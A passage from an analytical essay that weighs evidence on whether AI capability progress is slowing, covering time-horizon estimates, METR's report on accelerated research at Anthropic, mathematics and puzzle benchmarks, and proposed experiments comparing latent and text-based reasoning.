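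Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so reaching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 took

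log₂ (60 / 3.5) ≈ 4.1 doublings

and about 3.1 of those fell in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. All 2.4 doublings from there to Opus 4.5 fell in the harder stretch. If Fithian is right, a constant doubling time since early 2025 represents faster progress than the same doubling time did before.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. They found that the company's own version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reported that they were confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and that they attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. They saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

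This finding would be odd for a technology close to a plateau. It is less clear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders can't test them.

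Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is good evidence that Anthropic's progress hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence about why it sped up.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

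FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, each with an answer that software can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

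ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the games Lunt proposed, on which human knowledge wouldn't help. The model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive puzzle by trying things. People can solve every puzzle. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

That test used the foundation's standard software around the model. The same network scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. So most of what Astra lacked in the first test was a better way to keep track of earlier text, which required no change to the layers or the channel between tokens. Lunt can accept this result more easily than most sceptics, because he predicted that AI would beat many unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027.

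Both tests use questions whose answers were already known, unlike open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, which software can check line by line. OpenAI says results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

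Even a proof that passes the check needs human readers. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim or that the result is new or important. Mathematicians will need much longer than two months to judge hundreds of papers, and the total could shrink as they do. But even a few dozen sound and original results, on top of the unit distance problem, would make Lunt's "by accident" a strange description of the system that produced them.

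### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The report also gives success rates for tasks of different lengths in March and October. To turn these into horizons, we can fit the logistic curve that Ward and colleagues used, placing each band of task lengths at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

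| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. These figures are rough, because two points determine the curve exactly and three of the four horizons lie below the range of the data. Still, the last of the four agrees with Naam's estimates of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

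Naam's main point is that these horizons are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's tasks are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an expert in the particular field can, by one estimate, be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as Naam's. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

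Naam also argues that progress on real tasks has been much slower than forecast. The rough calculation above supports him at 80% success, but at 50% it gives nearly the pace of the benchmarks. Agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. Some of those failures are due to the tasks rather than the model. If one task in ten can't be done as described, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

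This reduces how much we can infer about research from the benchmark trends, but it doesn't look like a plateau. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to AI development, so Lunt's prediction about fully automated research still holds.

### Why a rising trend doesn't reveal a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon is heading for a maximum *K* and follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve on the way:

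*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Its growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *h*/*K*)

On an S-curve, when the horizon is a tenth of the maximum, it still grows at 90% of its original rate. A doubling time that started at 131 days would have lengthened to 146, which is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate. A hard limit at ten times today's level could therefore exist without anyone noticing. METR sees no sign of a slowdown in its data, but notes that tiny differences in data from only the left side of an S-curve lead to wildly different estimates of the maximum.

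This gives sceptics little support, because there's no evidence for a limit that doesn't show up in the record. But it does mean that the record is much stronger evidence against a plateau near the 2025 level than against one somewhere above the best human experts.

The measures also stop working for wildly superhuman abilities. A time horizon depends on how long people take to do a task, so it can't cover tasks that no person can do. A benchmark with known answers can show at most that a model matches the people who wrote it. Open problems can show more, but often few people have worked on them. Solving hundreds would be remarkable, but it would not show that the model was far beyond the best mathematicians on the problems they have spent their careers on.

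There is no agreed scale for drawing the curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale where each step means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows how badly a familiar scale can distort the curve.

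In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's work at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about that bottleneck, but a shortage could still occur later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, and faster researchers can't discover those without more chips.

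### Observations that would separate the views

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to say in advance what they would have to see to admit they were wrong. One candidate limit he gives is that finite depth prevents models from reasoning more than a fixed number of steps ahead, though he thought chain of thought had already partly refuted this. He expects something to get in the way of continued exponential growth but admits he has no idea what.

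His exercise works for all three positions in this debate. The table gives the prediction that follows most naturally from each, though not every supporter would accept it.

| Observation | The architecture will block progress | Human thought is limited too | The limits will be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from ever longer chains of thought | Shrinks quickly on hard problems | Continues as chains get longer | Continues, but gets expensive enough to make recurrence attractive |
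| Latent against text reasoning at equal compute, as models grow | Latent reasoning pulls further ahead | The two stay close | Latent reasoning gains a lead worth paying for |
| A deliberately narrower or wider token channel | Large effect on hard problems | Small effect once the model adapts | Moderate effect, mostly on cost |
| Original work without automatic checking | Rare in any transformer | Appears once models get suitable training | Limited at first, better after a change of design |
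| Companies adopt recurrence | Only after a stall and a long search, then a jump | Optional, with no jump | Within a few years, with a jump or a continued trend |

### Longer chains of thought

The most useful measurement would be how much harder a problem a model can solve with ten times as many tokens. If the work divides into written steps, ten times the tokens should allow a solution with about ten times as many steps, which would support the comparison with human thinkers. If the model is searching blindly with ten options at every step, the same increase allows only one more step, which would support Lunt's view that the number of tokens needed becomes hopelessly large.

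A developer could test how far one line of thought can go by giving one model the same unsolved or newly written problems with limits of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. Each run would have to be a single chain, since making many short attempts also improves the score. The longest run would take about 28 hours at 100 tokens a second.

A disappointing result could have causes other than the token bottleneck. A recurrent network would face the same exponential search if it hadn't learned which options to ignore. The model might also do badly because its training never included such long chains of reasoning, or because it had to replace earlier steps with a summary when its context window filled up. Repeating the test with a recurrent model of similar ability would help separate these causes.

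The results so far depend on the kind of problem. Written reasoning produced a huge gain on Greenblatt's competition problems, but his limit was 12,000 tokens. *The Tasteful Agent* found almost no gain from higher reasoning settings when models had to choose a direction for a long project. Lunt expects roughly this pattern, though missing evidence could also explain it.

### Latent and text reasoning in larger models

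Comparing latent reasoning with text reasoning requires pairs of models at several sizes, with both models in each pair given the same training text, reinforcement learning and total compute. How the gap changes with model size matters more than how large it is. If latent reasoning leads by two points and the lead is still two points in models a thousand times larger, it is a minor engineering gain. If the lead doubles with every tenfold increase in size, sceptics will have been right that reasoning in text wastes what large models work out.

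Small differences are hard to measure. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

if the questions each model gets wrong are unrelated. Comparing the models question by question reduces the error, but researchers would still need many thousands of questions to tell a lead of two points from one of three.

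Equal computing is also hard to define, because full-bandwidth feedback adds computing mainly in training, while looping adds it with every token. The better design can therefore depend on how much the model will be used. Engineers have also spent nine years tuning the standard transformer, so a new design that only matches it might have more room to improve.

The feedback designs tested so far gave modest gains that stayed the same across model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters. This result fits the second and third positions better than the first. But the tests covered a narrow range of sizes and did not include the reinforcement learning that makes leading models good at reasoning.

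### A narrower or wider channel

Narrowing the channel is cheaper than building a better one, and fewer people seem to have thought of it. A developer could restrict a model's reasoning to 1,000 common tokens, so that each one carries at most 10 bits instead of 16.6, and then retrain the model until it was used to the smaller vocabulary. If information per token is what limits its reasoning, it should need about

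16.6 / 10 ≈ 1.7 times

as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. If it needs hardly any more, the channel had capacity to spare.

Extra tokens also add serial depth, which might improve the model's reasoning and hide the harm from the narrower channel. Researchers would therefore have to compare both accuracy at equal length and length at equal accuracy. The model might also write more because rare words would take several tokens to spell out, even if its reasoning were no worse.

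Experiments that widen the channel have the opposite problem, because a new connection usually comes with new training. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by switching the feedback on and off in one trained model, and the switch changed its average score by about two points. When Engels and colleagues cut DiffusionGemma's vectors down to a few likely tokens, its scores didn't fall. Both results suggest the channel's width has a small effect, at least in models that never learned to use a wide one for long.

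### Work that no program can check

METR's November update included two tests that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

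Of the recent results, these best support Lunt's expectation that models will fail where the answer requires a new idea. In the same update, other abilities kept growing exponentially, so the weakness isn't just a sign of a poor model.

Training is the obvious rival explanation, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers. Open-ended work lacks such checks, so a recurrent network would face the same problem. Researchers could blame the architecture only if they gave a standard transformer and a recurrent model the same training on open-ended work and only the recurrent one improved.

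Experts should judge human and AI proposals mixed together without labels, and later check which ideas worked, since an idea can sound clever and still fail. That later check makes the test slow. If models trained on thousands of expert judgements still produced nothing useful after a few years, while their mathematics kept improving, sceptics would have a much stronger case.

### Adoption and a jump in the trend

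If leading companies adopt recurrence, the trends should show whether it mattered, but they won't neatly separate the three positions. Astral Codex Ten expects a new design to continue the old trend at the same rate, so an unbroken trend after the change would fit both its view and the view that the bottleneck was never important. To tell these two views apart, researchers would need to check whether the trend had slowed before the change, because a new design can only restore a trend that has started to slow.

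Astra may be the first case. GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch's trend of 14 points a year gives an expected score of about 165 for September 2026. Astra scored 167. By the rule of thumb of five points per doubling of the time horizon, the extra two points equal 0.4 doublings, or less than two months of ordinary progress. So if Astra does loop its layers, the change didn't lift it far above the trend. However, looping leaves the token bottleneck in place, and Pachocki's statement about depth implies that OpenAI used little looping.

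A real jump or slowdown could easily have a cause other than the architecture. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. A sceptic might mistake that slowdown for the limit of the architecture. If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a new recurrent model could also be well above the old trend even if recurrence contributed nothing.

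The clearest evidence would come from a company that trained two versions of a leading model, one with recurrence and one without, and published both sets of scores. Companies probably run smaller versions of this experiment before they commit to a design, but they have little reason to publish the results. Publishing a large gain would reveal a trade secret and revive fears of a race towards models whose reasoning nobody can read.
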